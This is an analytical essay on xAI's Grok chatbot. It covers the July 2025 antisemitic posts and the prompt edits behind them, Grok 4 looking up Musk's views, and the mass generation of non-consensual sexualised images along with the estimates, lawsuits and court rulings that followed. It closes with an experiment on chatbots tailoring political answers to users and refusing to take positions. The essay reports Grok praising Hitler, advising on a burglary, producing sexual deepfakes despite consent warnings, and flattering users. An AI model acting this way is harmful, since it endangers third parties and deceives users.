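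xAI risked offence. Somebody at the company once wrote that Grok was not afraid to offend people, and nobody writes that without expecting some people to be offended. On xAI's account the old instructions came back by accident, but the accident explains only why they were active on 8 July. xAI had still written them.

xAI disowned the praise of Hitler. It took the bot offline, deleted posts and apologised. Neither the published line nor the old ones asked for anything of the kind, and the burglary advice had no connection with political correctness at all.

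Grok's remark about surnames broke xAI's published instruction, which allowed politically incorrect claims only if they were substantiated. The remark is harder to judge because it is the sort of generalisation that some people mean by "politically incorrect", but a troll's made-up name did not substantiate it.

A company can get what it asked for and still fail by its own standard. An editor who wants sharper columns might tell her columnists to stop worrying about whom they upset, and expect angry letters. If a columnist then invents a quotation, the new policy may have made that more likely, but the column still breaks the newspaper's rules. A general instruction covers cases its author never imagined, and the author's other rules still apply in those cases.

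Language models widen this gap. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. An instruction shifts the probability of many kinds of reply, including some that the developer would never have approved. Instructions can also combine badly. Matching a user's tone is harmless in a thread of cat jokes, and so is a willingness to offend when nobody in the thread is hateful, but in a thread started by a troll the two together can lead Grok to post extremist content.

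Musk said on 13 July that the internet contains a huge amount of bad left-wing writing, a smaller amount of bad right-wing writing and "not much in the middle", according to Maginative. If that is true of Grok's training data, pushing the model away from one side could easily send it past the middle to the other.

Grok had already shown in May how a wanted trait can go wrong, when it called itself "skeptical" of the Holocaust's death toll because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI's prompt of about that time included a warning not to defer automatically to mainstream authority, though nobody has shown that the warning caused the reply. xAI wanted Grok to be sceptical of authority, but doubting one of the best-documented crimes in history is a failure for any product that claims to seek the truth.

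That episode also makes it harder to separate what xAI risked from what it disowned. By July the company had seen its own product cast doubt on the Holocaust, and it then told Grok to be bolder. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that anyone who makes a chatbot more "politically incorrect" will get a flood of such posts. If xAI's staff expected some of those posts to be antisemitic, they accepted that risk too, even if they sincerely regretted the result.

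### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and replied "Israel". The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in one case the reasoning included the comment that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*.

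The behaviour was inconsistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, Grok exceeded the one-word limit with a long answer that included a table of arguments from both sides.

Unlike in the earlier episodes, xAI didn't blame a change to the instructions. Willison read Grok 4's system prompt and found no mention of Musk's opinions. His best guess was that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, so when someone asked for its opinion, its reasoning often led to Musk's posts. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

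xAI's explanation was similar. By 13 July it had added a note to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that it was working on a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). On 15 July it told Grok to base its responses on "independent analysis" and not on beliefs stated by Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also fixed a second fault. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet, because it doesn't have one, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. So the posts of 8 July had returned to Grok as search results.

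Of the four episodes, this is the clearest case of a company failing by its own standard. xAI described the fault in terms of its stated aim of seeking the truth, which a chatbot isn't doing when it copies its owner's opinion, even if that opinion is right. The fix also reduced Musk's influence over the answers, which would be surprising if he had secretly ordered the searches.

### How much the apology is worth

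An apology is easy to make, and xAI had good reasons to make one in July whatever it thought of the posts. Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. xAI was also trying to sell Grok 4 to software developers, and Willison told the Associated Press that people buying software "don't want surprises" like MechaHitler.

xAI's account of the cause was convenient too. It blamed old code, cleared the language model that the company sells, and depended on instructions that outsiders could not look up. It was also not the first explanation. On 8 July the Grok account called the posts an error "from an earlier model iteration", and the next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Musk's explanation fits xAI's finding about matching the tone of a thread. It fits less well with the Nazi references that, as Engadget reports, Grok sometimes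 made without prompting.

*xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* notes that xAI had offered similar explanations in February and May. Three times in five months, the company blamed a change its leadership had not intended. These explanations are damaging even if they are true. In May xAI promised employees could not modify the prompt without review, and less than eight weeks later a code update added eleven instructions to it. Users who relied on that promise would have expected it to cover such an update, even if nobody edited the prompt directly. xAI also says it normally tests changes to the bot before release, partly by having people try to provoke it. Either it skipped those tests for this update or the tests missed the problem.

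The argument doesn't depend on whether xAI's apology was sincere, because the standard comes from what xAI said before 8 July. Its published prompt required Grok to substantiate its claims. Its manual for human raters ruled out imposing opinions that confirm a user's bias, which Grok did for much of 8 July by xAI's own account. xAI also said it aimed to serve people "of all backgrounds", which presumably includes people with Jewish surnames such as Steinberg. Even if "truth-seeking" is a vague standard, the July posts clearly failed to meet it.

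### The return of "politically incorrect"

xAI's edits to its prompts are a better guide to its intentions than its apology. The bot on X has its own system prompt, separate from the one for Grok 4 elsewhere, so the wording could disappear from one and stay in the other.

| July 2025 | What xAI did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Told the bot on X not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims | The Decoder |
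| 7, about 11 PM Pacific | Added the eleven old instructions by accident | *groks instructies* |
| 8 | Deleted the "politically incorrect" line and turned the bot off | Michigan Public; *groks instructies* |
| 9 | Released Grok 4, which still had the line when Willison checked on 11 July | Willison |
| 11 | Told the bot to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly | The Decoder |
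| 12 | Apologised and blamed three of the old instructions | *groks instructies* |
| 15 | Restored an earlier prompt for the bot that allowed "politically incorrect" answers | The Decoder |
| 15 | Told Grok 4 not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs | The Decoder |

The line was therefore missing from the bot on X for only a week. Grok's political answers moved left just after the scandal and moved back days later, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*, which summarises tests by The New York Times.

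One revised prompt from that month was also stricter. The Decoder reports that it required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" and told Grok to avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be manipulating or provoking it. These changes address what went wrong on 8 July fairly directly. So xAI learned from its own incident and changed its safeguards, but it kept the same aim.

The restored line and the Grok 4.1 prompt that followed in November show that xAI still wanted a politically incorrect chatbot, not that it wanted the Nazism. xAI brought back the line about substantiated claims, but the revised instructions that The Decoder quotes do not include the old ones about matching a post's tone or being unafraid to offend. The other change of 15 July supports the same reading, since xAI kept one behaviour that had embarrassed it and tried to remove another, which it didn't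 want, on the same day.

The restoration also doesn't prove that the line was harmless. xAI wanted to keep the line, so it had a motive to find the fault elsewhere, and only xAI ran the tests. But the restoration does change how we should judge any later incident. xAI could say on 8 July that it had never seen its instructions lead to praise of Hitler, but it could not say so after 15 July. If the restored wording contributed to another such incident, xAI would have accepted the risk knowingly.

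## The case that some standards bind every developer

A developer will rarely fail its own standards if it sets them low enough. Critics could hold xAI to its own words in July 2025 because it had promised truth and evidence, but a company that had promised nothing would have escaped that criticism whatever its chatbot wrote. Other critics therefore appeal to a *common standard*, a requirement that applies whatever the developer's aims, such as a law or a duty not to harm third parties. Wanting a different product doesn't excuse a developer for breaking a common standard.

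The strongest argument for common standards comes from the sexualised images of real people that Grok produced in large numbers in December 2025 and January 2026. The people in those images had not chosen Grok, and many had probably never used it.

### The images and the estimates

xAI gave all users Grok's image tools in December 2025, according to Virginia's later lawsuit, which Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* describes. On X, people could ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result in public. From late December, users asked for sexualised versions of photographs of women and children. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest took off on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over nine days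 Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

This kind of harm was already well known. At its peak in 2023, a forum called Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 fake sexual videos of real people. In February 2024, Google publicly listed sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people among the problems of earlier image generators. The episode repeated the harm on a much larger scale, and the developer's own social network published the results.

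The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which calculated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period and classified them with the help of AI. It counted 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000 across the full set.

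The sample is large enough for the first figure, which chance alone would shift by only about 1% either way. The second figure depends on 101 images, and the same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. This estimate is also more sensitive to misclassified images. If the CCDH wrongly judged 20 of the 20,000 images to show a child, the estimate is about 4,600 too high, and if it missed 20, the estimate is too low by the same amount. Guessing a person's age from an altered photograph is difficult, so errors of this size are quite possible.

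The CCDH's figure of 3 million counts sexualised images, which it defined as those showing someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. As Conger and colleagues describe it, the definition doesn't depend on consent, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. The number of victims may also differ from the number of images, since one person can appear in many. IBTimes UK's *Oregon and Virginia Sue Elon Musk's SpaceX Under Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) notes that nobody has established how many people the images depicted.

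Two other groups counted differently and got lower shares. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them. It also found people who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%, but that figure includes non-sexual images and relies on age estimates from Google's Gemini model.

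Even the lowest of these estimates implies well over a million sexualised images in nine days. The argument for a common standard would hold even if the number were much lower, because a single sexualised image of a child breaks the rule.

### xAI's response in January

xAI's first response was to say that "legacy media lies", as Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, reports. X's safety team then warned that anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who had uploaded it. The company thus moved within days from denying the story to blaming users.

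On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation on its network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. Virginia later called this a way of making the images "profitable". The state alleges that X's revenue from mobile in-app purchases rose 18% in a single day, according to Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

X went further on 14 January, saying that nobody could use Grok's account on X to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis" and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that people could still make sexual images in private through Grok's own app and website. According to NDTV, xAI also said that it blocked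 images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal", so the restriction depended partly on local law.

In early February Reuters tested Grok again and found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even when the testers warned that the subjects had not consented. NDTV, which summarises the tests, adds that xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions. The test results are more damaging than the gaps in January because a safeguard against non-consensual images should work at least when the user admits that there is no consent.

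By then Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans, and governments in Britain, India and elsewhere were investigating. These countries disagree about much political and sexual expression, so their similar reactions are some evidence that the standard is shared and not just the taste of xAI's competitors.

### "A feature, not a bug"

On 23 January 2026, 35 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to xAI. They noted that the company had used Grok's permissiveness as a selling point and wrote that the ability to create non-consensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug" (quoted in Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2026). The signatories came from both parties and included the attorneys general of New York and Oregon as well as those of Utah, Oklahoma and Wyoming.

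The attorneys general wanted xAI to explain how it would stop Grok from making nonconsensual, sexually explicit images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. They also acknowledged that xAI's new measures appeared to have reduced the volume of these images, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office.

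The letter as a whole claims less than its phrase "a feature, not a bug", which taken literally would mean that xAI wanted non-consensual images and chose that behaviour. In their legal analysis, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, Singer, Chun and colleagues (2026) point out that the attorneys general did not accuse xAI of designing the platform for malicious purposes. The attorneys general also recognised similar problems on other AI platforms, but singled out Grok partly because xAI had connected it to a huge social network. Most of the states had not announced a formal investigation. Ten days earlier, eight US senators had written to X and other AI companies about the same kind of image, according to the National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026), so officials were not applying the standard to xAI alone.

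Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that xAI removed "industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a lagging product, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, alleges that the company "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards in place". Former employees' accounts support part of what the states allege.

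The slogan's meaning had changed since January, when the 35 attorneys general applied it to the ability to make the images. Jones and Rayfield applied it to the weakness of the safeguards. Their claim is easier to defend, because a company can forbid an output, sincerely dislike it, and still decide not to spend much on preventing it. The images would then be an accepted risk, and if xAI's rules already prohibited them, they would also be a failure by xAI's own standard.

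### The company's reply

xAI, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence, denies that its design is to blame. On the day of the lawsuits, X's safety account posted that people who used Grok for explicit deepfakes had "deliberately" violated its terms of service, as Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* reports. The company said that these users had also worked around its safeguards, and that it had moved quickly to strengthen them. It says it automatically screens every prompt before Grok makes an image, and every image afterwards, according to Gantert (2026), in *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*. It has also sued at least two people in the United States whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

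Part of this reply is right. A person who sexualises a stranger's photograph is responsible for it, and no filter will stop everyone determined to get past it. A developer that has taken every reasonable precaution shouldn't bear the same blame as one that hasn't tried.

But users can break a rule without evading a safeguard. X announced its restriction on bikini pictures only in mid-January, after Grok had posted millions of images, so many earlier users may have broken xAI's terms without having to evade anything. Gantert reports that the plaintiffs in a proposed class action in California make a more serious claim, that xAI's "spicy" mode almost always produced nudity even when the user had not requested it. If that is true, it makes little sense to blame users for nudity they didn't request.

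Salvaggio objects to the reply for another reason, arguing that developers can limit what an image tool produces at several stages, starting with the training data. OpenAI, for example, removed pornographic pictures from the data for its DALL-E image generator. Developers can also rewrite a user's request or check the finished image before showing it. Grok already labelled some images as unsafe for work and made users click to view them. xAI could have used the same detection to keep such images off X.

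This argument has a limit, because detecting that an image is sexual doesn't establish whether the person in it is real or has consented. Blocking every flagged image would also have blocked adult content that xAI meant to allow. But xAI could at least have stopped Grok from publishing flagged images made from other people's photographs.

### What the courts have decided

The allegations against xAI are unproven. Virginia and Oregon had only just filed their suits by late November 2026, and no court had ruled on their substance. In the California class action, the judge refused in September to move the case to Texas or put it on hold, but that ruling doesn't decide whether the plaintiffs are right.

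The most important rulings so far concern a Minnesota law, the first in the United States to target "nudification" tools themselves. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. The penalty can reach $500,000. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that lawmakers passed it by 197 votes to 1. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

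xAI calls the law a "clumsy attempt to prohibit nudification" that violates the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. TechSpot reports its objection that the law could cover shirtless men and harmless pictures in swimwear, and its calculation that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images would owe $50 billion. These are serious objections. A developer facing such penalties would probably block many lawful images to be safe.

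Judge Donovan Frank refused twice to suspend the law, at the end of July and again on 4 September. He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that it had waited too long to sue. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes that he did not decide the First Amendment question. On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold during the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The appeal judges may think xAI has a good free speech argument, but the order doesn't show which argument persuaded them.

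xAI did not argue that images like these are acceptable in a bold or irreverent product. Frank wrote that the state has an interest in curbing them and that xAI "does not dispute" this. xAI told the appeals court that Grok has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in xAI lawsuit*. So the company and the state agree about the aim and disagree about how far a law may go to achieve it. If the courts eventually strike this law down, they may leave room for a narrower one.

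### Testing a product against its promises

Virginia and Oregon are relying on consumer protection law, which doesn't require them to show that Grok should have resembled ChatGPT. In a typical deception case, a court compares what the company told its customers with the actual product. If the company's statements were false or misleading about something that would matter to an ordinary customer, it may have broken the law. States differ on details such as whether the company must have known that its statements were untrue.

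The main statements at issue in Virginia's case are the promises of "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity, which the state claims the product contradicted. Its investigators, using a test account shortly before the lawsuit, found that Grok still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without asking about consent, according to Fox 5 DC. Virginia also alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house for such reports between September and December 2025. The state says more than 90% of them were initially unusable by police because xAI had left out basic information about users and their location.

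xAI will presumably answer that "zero tolerance" describes how it treats offenders and doesn't guarantee that every safeguard works. That is a plausible reading of the phrase. It is less plausible for the specific announcement that nobody could make revealing images of real people, which X published while Grok's separate app still allowed them. The announcement concerned only Grok's account on X, however, so its exact wording could matter a great deal.

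Virginia also quotes xAI's 2023 promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject. This is good evidence about the company's product values but weak evidence of deception, since customers who read it would expect fewer restrictions. Baltimore, which sued xAI in March 2026, cites a claim better suited to showing deception. According to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*, the city alleges that xAI promoted Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people.

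This kind of law resembles the argument that a company failed by its own standard, but it adds penalties. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, plus the company's profits from the alleged deception. Developers can choose different values for their products, but none of them may mislead people about those values. A company could therefore avoid a charge of deception by honestly advertising its weak safeguards. xAI did something like this when it warned users that Unhinged Mode would offend them.

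The law also protects the product's users more directly than it protects the people in the pictures. Jones says he is seeking justice for the "millions of Virginians" with X accounts whom the company misled. A woman who had no account and had read none of xAI's promises could still find a sexualised picture of herself on X, but it would be hard to call her a deceived customer.

### Testing a product against a safer design

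US design-defect law fits her situation better, at least in principle. It is part of product liability, which lets people sue a manufacturer over harm from a dangerous product, and courts have long allowed bystanders to bring such claims. A pedestrian hit by a car with badly designed brakes can sue the manufacturer without having bought the car. Virginia and Oregon make many allegations about Grok's design, but their suits are not claims of this kind.

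In many states, the injured person has to show that the manufacturer could have foreseen the risk and reduced it with a reasonable alternative design. The court weighs the harm the alternative would have prevented against its added expense and any loss of usefulness. The design was defective if omitting the alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. Courts in some states ask instead whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and some use both tests.

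A rival's failure helps show that the risk was foreseeable. By December 2025, a developer of image tools could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen sexual deepfakes. A developer would meet this part of the test whether it missed the lesson or understood it and went ahead anyway. That difference may matter for punishment, but the design could be defective in either case.

A rival's safer product helps to show that an alternative existed. Virginia alleges that most major AI developers designed their products so that people couldn't use them to make sexualised images, and that xAI declined to do the same. If this is right, xAI can't easily say that such safeguards were technically impossible. The comparison is evidence of what engineers can build, even if the rivals had different values.

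xAI's own January restrictions could be evidence of the same thing. US federal courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that the earlier design was defective, because that would discourage repairs. They may accept it as proof that the repair was possible, if the manufacturer disputes this.

The developer's values do matter when a court considers whether the alternative was reasonable. A convertible protects passengers less than a car with a steel roof, but a steel roof isn't a reasonable alternative for people who want a convertible. xAI could similarly argue that an image tool with no sexual content is a different product. A court would then have to look for a safer version of the product xAI wanted to sell, such as one that allows sexual images of invented adults but won't undress people in photographs.

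xAI says its terms of service forbid explicit images of real people made without their consent, so it can't claim that a filter against them would remove something valuable from Grok. It can still object that the filter would be expensive or would block too many permitted images by mistake. Pfefferkorn's comments about grey areas suggest that these problems may be worse for a permissive product than for a strict one. But they would have to be very serious to outweigh harm on the scale seen in January 2026.

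Such a claim would face other difficulties. US courts haven't settled whether AI software is a "product" for this purpose. Product liability also developed mainly around physical injury, whereas the harm here is mostly humiliation, fear and damage to reputation. Salvaggio adds that nobody knows whether Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers material that an AI system generates. The reasoning is still useful because it shows how a rival's product can be relevant evidence against a developer that never wanted to build anything like it.

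### People who never chose the product

The moral argument for a common standard is simpler than either legal one. Users' choice is a reason to allow features like Unhinged Mode, but it doesn't cover the women in the altered photographs. They couldn't have protected themselves by using Claude instead of Grok or by leaving X, because somebody else could still upload their picture. Conger and colleagues report that one woman wrote on X about an image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." The argument is even stronger for children, because they can't give valid permission.

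The developer's own calculation can easily leave these people out. The low-cost developer in the earlier example keeps a permissive setting worth 2 a year because a 5% chance of losing 20 has an expected cost of only 1. If an incident would also cost outsiders 60, the total expected cost is 5% of 80, or 4, which is twice what the developer gains. The developer still keeps the setting because it pays only a quarter of that cost. If a court makes it pay the other 60, its own expected cost rises to 4 and it drops the setting, even if its view of what makes a good chatbot hasn't changed.

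That calculation leaves out what users gain, which may be considerable when the setting lets them make jokes. That omission matters much less for images that xAI itself says nobody should make. xAI also accepts the principle behind the argument, since it says Grok's users must not harm others. Critics who hold the company to a duty not to harm third parties are therefore not imposing Google's or OpenAI's values on it.

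The company does dispute some of the consequences. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing it over sexualised images that Grok users made of her. According to NDTV, it has replied that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content can't breach a person's right to privacy. If the court accepts this, adults like Asato may have to rely on other laws. But the moral complaint would remain, because a fake can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake. Many of Grok's images were also realistic.

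Lack of consent can't be the whole argument, though. Politicians don't consent to cartoons of themselves, and people in the news don't consent to unflattering articles. A rule that let anyone veto any picture of themselves would end a lot of satire, including Grok's image of Trump as Rambo. The argument also depends on the particular harm of sexual exposure, and perhaps on the picture adding almost nothing to public debate. This leaves hard cases, such as a politician in a swimsuit. The CCDH had to draw a similar line when it decided which images to count, and xAI's objection to the Minnesota law concerns the same kind of case.

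The argument applies quite well to Grok's advice to a user in July 2025 on how to break into a particular man's house. That advice endangered someone who had no part in the conversation, and no preference for an irreverent chatbot could justify it. The argument applies much less well to the political tone of Grok's answers. A sarcastic reply about socialism, or a sceptical one about the press, may annoy many people without harming anyone in particular. Praise of Hitler falls between these cases. It threatens and degrades a group of people who didn't ask for it, but countries disagree about whether the law should forbid it.

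The law alone can't settle such cases, because some laws are bad standards. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted its president, but most people outside Turkey wouldn't say that every developer has a duty to prevent such insults. Colorado's law on AI discrimination, which xAI is challenging, also applies regardless of the developer's aims. Developers and governments also disagree about sexual content that consenting adults make for themselves. In all these areas, wanting a different product may still be a good answer to a developer's critics.

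## How to tell whether a behaviour was intended

A developer can defend a behaviour by saying it wanted a different product only if it intended that behaviour. xAI's defenders and many of its critics first disagree about whether xAI intended Grok's behaviour. The defenders think xAI chose to make a blunter chatbot, while these critics think it lost control of Grok and then called the result a philosophy. Most of Grok's outputs fit either account, so settling the dispute requires other evidence.

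An observation supports intent only if it is more likely when the developer intended the behaviour than when it did not. Suppose, for illustration, that we give even odds that xAI meant Grok's political answers to lean right, and then learn that they do. If that lean was 90% likely with the intention and 50% likely without it, the chance of intent rises only to 64%. But chatbots rarely end up on the right by accident. Timoneda cites a study in which 25 of 26 models scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire. If we instead suppose the lean was only 10% likely without the intention, the chance of intent rises to 90%. xAI could object that other developers made their models lean left, in which case those models are a poor guide to what happens by accident.

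### Kinds of evidence and their weaknesses

The aims a developer stated before the event are the easiest evidence to find, but they are usually too general to settle a particular case, and people can disagree about what they mean. According to Timoneda, xAI promised in 2023 to make Grok more politically neutral, after an early audit found that it leaned left. By 2025 the company had moved Grok's answers to the right. Someone who thinks most chatbots are biased to the left might honestly call the new answers neutral.

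Internal documents, such as xAI's manual for raters, are more specific. But leakers choose which documents to release, and those documents may be out of date.

If a behaviour continues after it is exposed, that is persuasive evidence of intent when the behaviour was easy to remove, as with the "politically incorrect" line that xAI put back into its prompts. It is little evidence when the behaviour was hard to remove. Grok's progressive answers frustrated Musk for years after its launch in 2023, but they continued because xAI did not know how to get rid of them all.

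Errors that run mostly in one direction are another clue that a behaviour was intended, because carelessness tends to cause errors in many directions. The February 2025 instruction protected only Musk and Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation, so someone must have written it deliberately, though it may have been one employee's policy rather than the company's. Training data can also tilt a model without anyone having planned it.

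Insiders can describe warnings, meetings and decisions that outsiders never see. But they often know only their own part of the company, and some left on bad terms. They may also fail to separate what they saw a manager do from their guesses about why.

Outsiders can't produce a leaked manual or a witness whenever they want one, but they can measure selective effects for themselves.

### A theory of costs and goals

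In September 2026 Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, published a large experiment on how chatbots treat users with different politics. His theory starts from a problem every developer faces, which is how a chatbot should respond when somebody asks whether abortion should be legal. Journalists may report a direct answer as the company's opinion. A chatbot that agrees with whoever is asking tells different people different things, which looks like manipulation once somebody notices. Refusing to take a position avoids both problems but doesn't help the user.

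These drawbacks depend on the topic. Agreeing with people about pizza does a developer no harm, and condemning Nazism does it very little, so chatbots should behave much alike on such questions and differ most on contested ones. The drawbacks also depend on the developer. A company working under China's rules for generative AI faces different penalties from an American one, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users attracts more scrutiny than a niche product.

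Developers also have different goals. This part of the theory resembles the earlier model, in which well-informed companies with different benefits and costs make different choices, but Timoneda draws testable predictions from it. xAI's leaders had presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants, so he expected Grok to accommodate conservative users more than liberal ones. OpenAI tells its models not to have a political agenda, and Anthropic publishes scores for even-handedness, so he expected their systems to treat both groups alike. He expected differences for Google, Mistral and DeepSeek but did not predict their direction.

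Timoneda calls the resulting policy a "speech regime". It covers whom a system answers, what position it takes, and what it conveys when it takes none, depending on the topic and what it knows about the user. He argues that average scores hide this policy. On a scale from 0 to 10, a chatbot that refuses everyone, one that always recommends a compromise, and one that agrees with each side in turn can all average 5.

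### The experiment

Timoneda registered the systems, scripts and scoring rules before he collected the data. He tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza.

In each conversation, a scripted user first reveals a view over seven messages. On abortion, the strongly conservative user says that life starts at conception and ends by calling for a total ban, while the strongly liberal user says that politicians should leave the decision to a woman and her doctor. Other users are moderate or undecided. All then ask, "So should abortion be legal?" and press twice for a direct answer without hinting at the answer they want. Because the scripts differ only in the user's views, and Timoneda assigned those views at random, any systematic difference in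 the answers comes from the views. In other conversations, the user reveals nothing and starts with the question.

He ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user, 7,500 in all, and collected 22,500 answers to the main questions. At the end of the political conversations, the user asked the system to place the user on an ideological scale. When the systems agreed, their placements generally matched the views in the script, so they had detected the user's politics.

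GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged every answer, first labelling it as taking a position, presenting one as plain fact, or refusing. An answer that lists the arguments on both sides and endorses neither counts as a refusal, although many earlier researchers would have scored it as moderate. The judges scored the remaining answers from 0 to 10. They agreed on the label 94% of the time, and Timoneda left out the answers on which they disagreed. Both judges were also among the models being tested, which is a worry, but his main results on these topics held when he used either judge alone. The comparison with human judgement is more limited. He had hand-scored 700 answers from a pilot on abortion, but the judges labelled most of those as refusals and scored only 145. Their scores for those 145 correlated with his at 0.74.

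### The answers on abortion

The table shows how the six systems answered. A score of 0 means abortion should be illegal in all cases, and a score of 10 means it should be legal in all cases.

| System | Answers refused | When it took a position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | Averaged 4.82 for strongly conservative users and 8.40 for strongly liberal ones |
| Claude | 92% | Mostly moderate; answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and others about 3% |
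| Grok | 85% | Averaged 0.07 for strongly conservative users and 4.05 for strongly liberal ones |
| DeepSeek | 76% | Averaged 0.09 for strongly conservative users and 8.21 for strongly liberal ones |
| Mistral | 78% | Averaged 6.65 for strongly conservative users and 8.35 for strongly liberal ones |
| Gemma | 100% | Never took a position |

Grok did what Timoneda had predicted. It endorsed a total ban when answering strongly conservative users, and offered something slightly more restrictive than a compromise to strongly liberal ones. It was also the only system that argued against users while they were still explaining their views. By the strongly liberal user's last statement, Grok's replies averaged 3.49, on the restrictive side of the scale.

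But GPT's pattern was nearly the reverse of Grok's. It gave liberals nearly everything they wanted and offered conservatives a compromise. The gap between the two groups was about 3.6 points for GPT and 4.0 for Grok. OpenAI says it wants neutrality, so if unequal treatment proved intent, we would have to conclude that OpenAI secretly wants a liberal chatbot. Claude answered strongly conservative users far more often than anyone else, and Anthropic hasn't announced any such aim. DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives somewhat more often than liberals, and neither company has announced that as an aim.

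The results for Grok are therefore evidence of intent mainly because they match a direction that xAI had announced. A correct prediction about one company is useful but limited support. Grok also refused so often that its estimate is based on only 122 answers. If it would have given the least favourable possible answers to the questions it refused, the pattern could disappear or even reverse, but the pattern holds under a milder and more plausible assumption about those answers.

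Grok's answers on Catalan independence give some further support. Whenever Grok took a position, it leaned towards keeping Catalonia in Spain, as Spanish conservatives do, whatever the user had said. It also refused supporters of independence more often than opponents. xAI has made no promises about Catalonia, so probably nobody wrote an instruction about it. A general preference in training could have spread to this subject, or Grok may have learned the position from its training data.

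### Pizza, Nazism and the climate

Every system agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, and Grok, which flattered both sides, did so most strongly. On abortion, Grok followed conservatives further than liberals, which a chatbot that merely flatters people would not have done. Some developers might argue that their models can't help adapting to the user, but Timoneda takes the contrast between topics as evidence that restraint on politics is a policy. That evidence is convincing about how the product behaves, but training can give a product a policy that nobody at the company wrote down.

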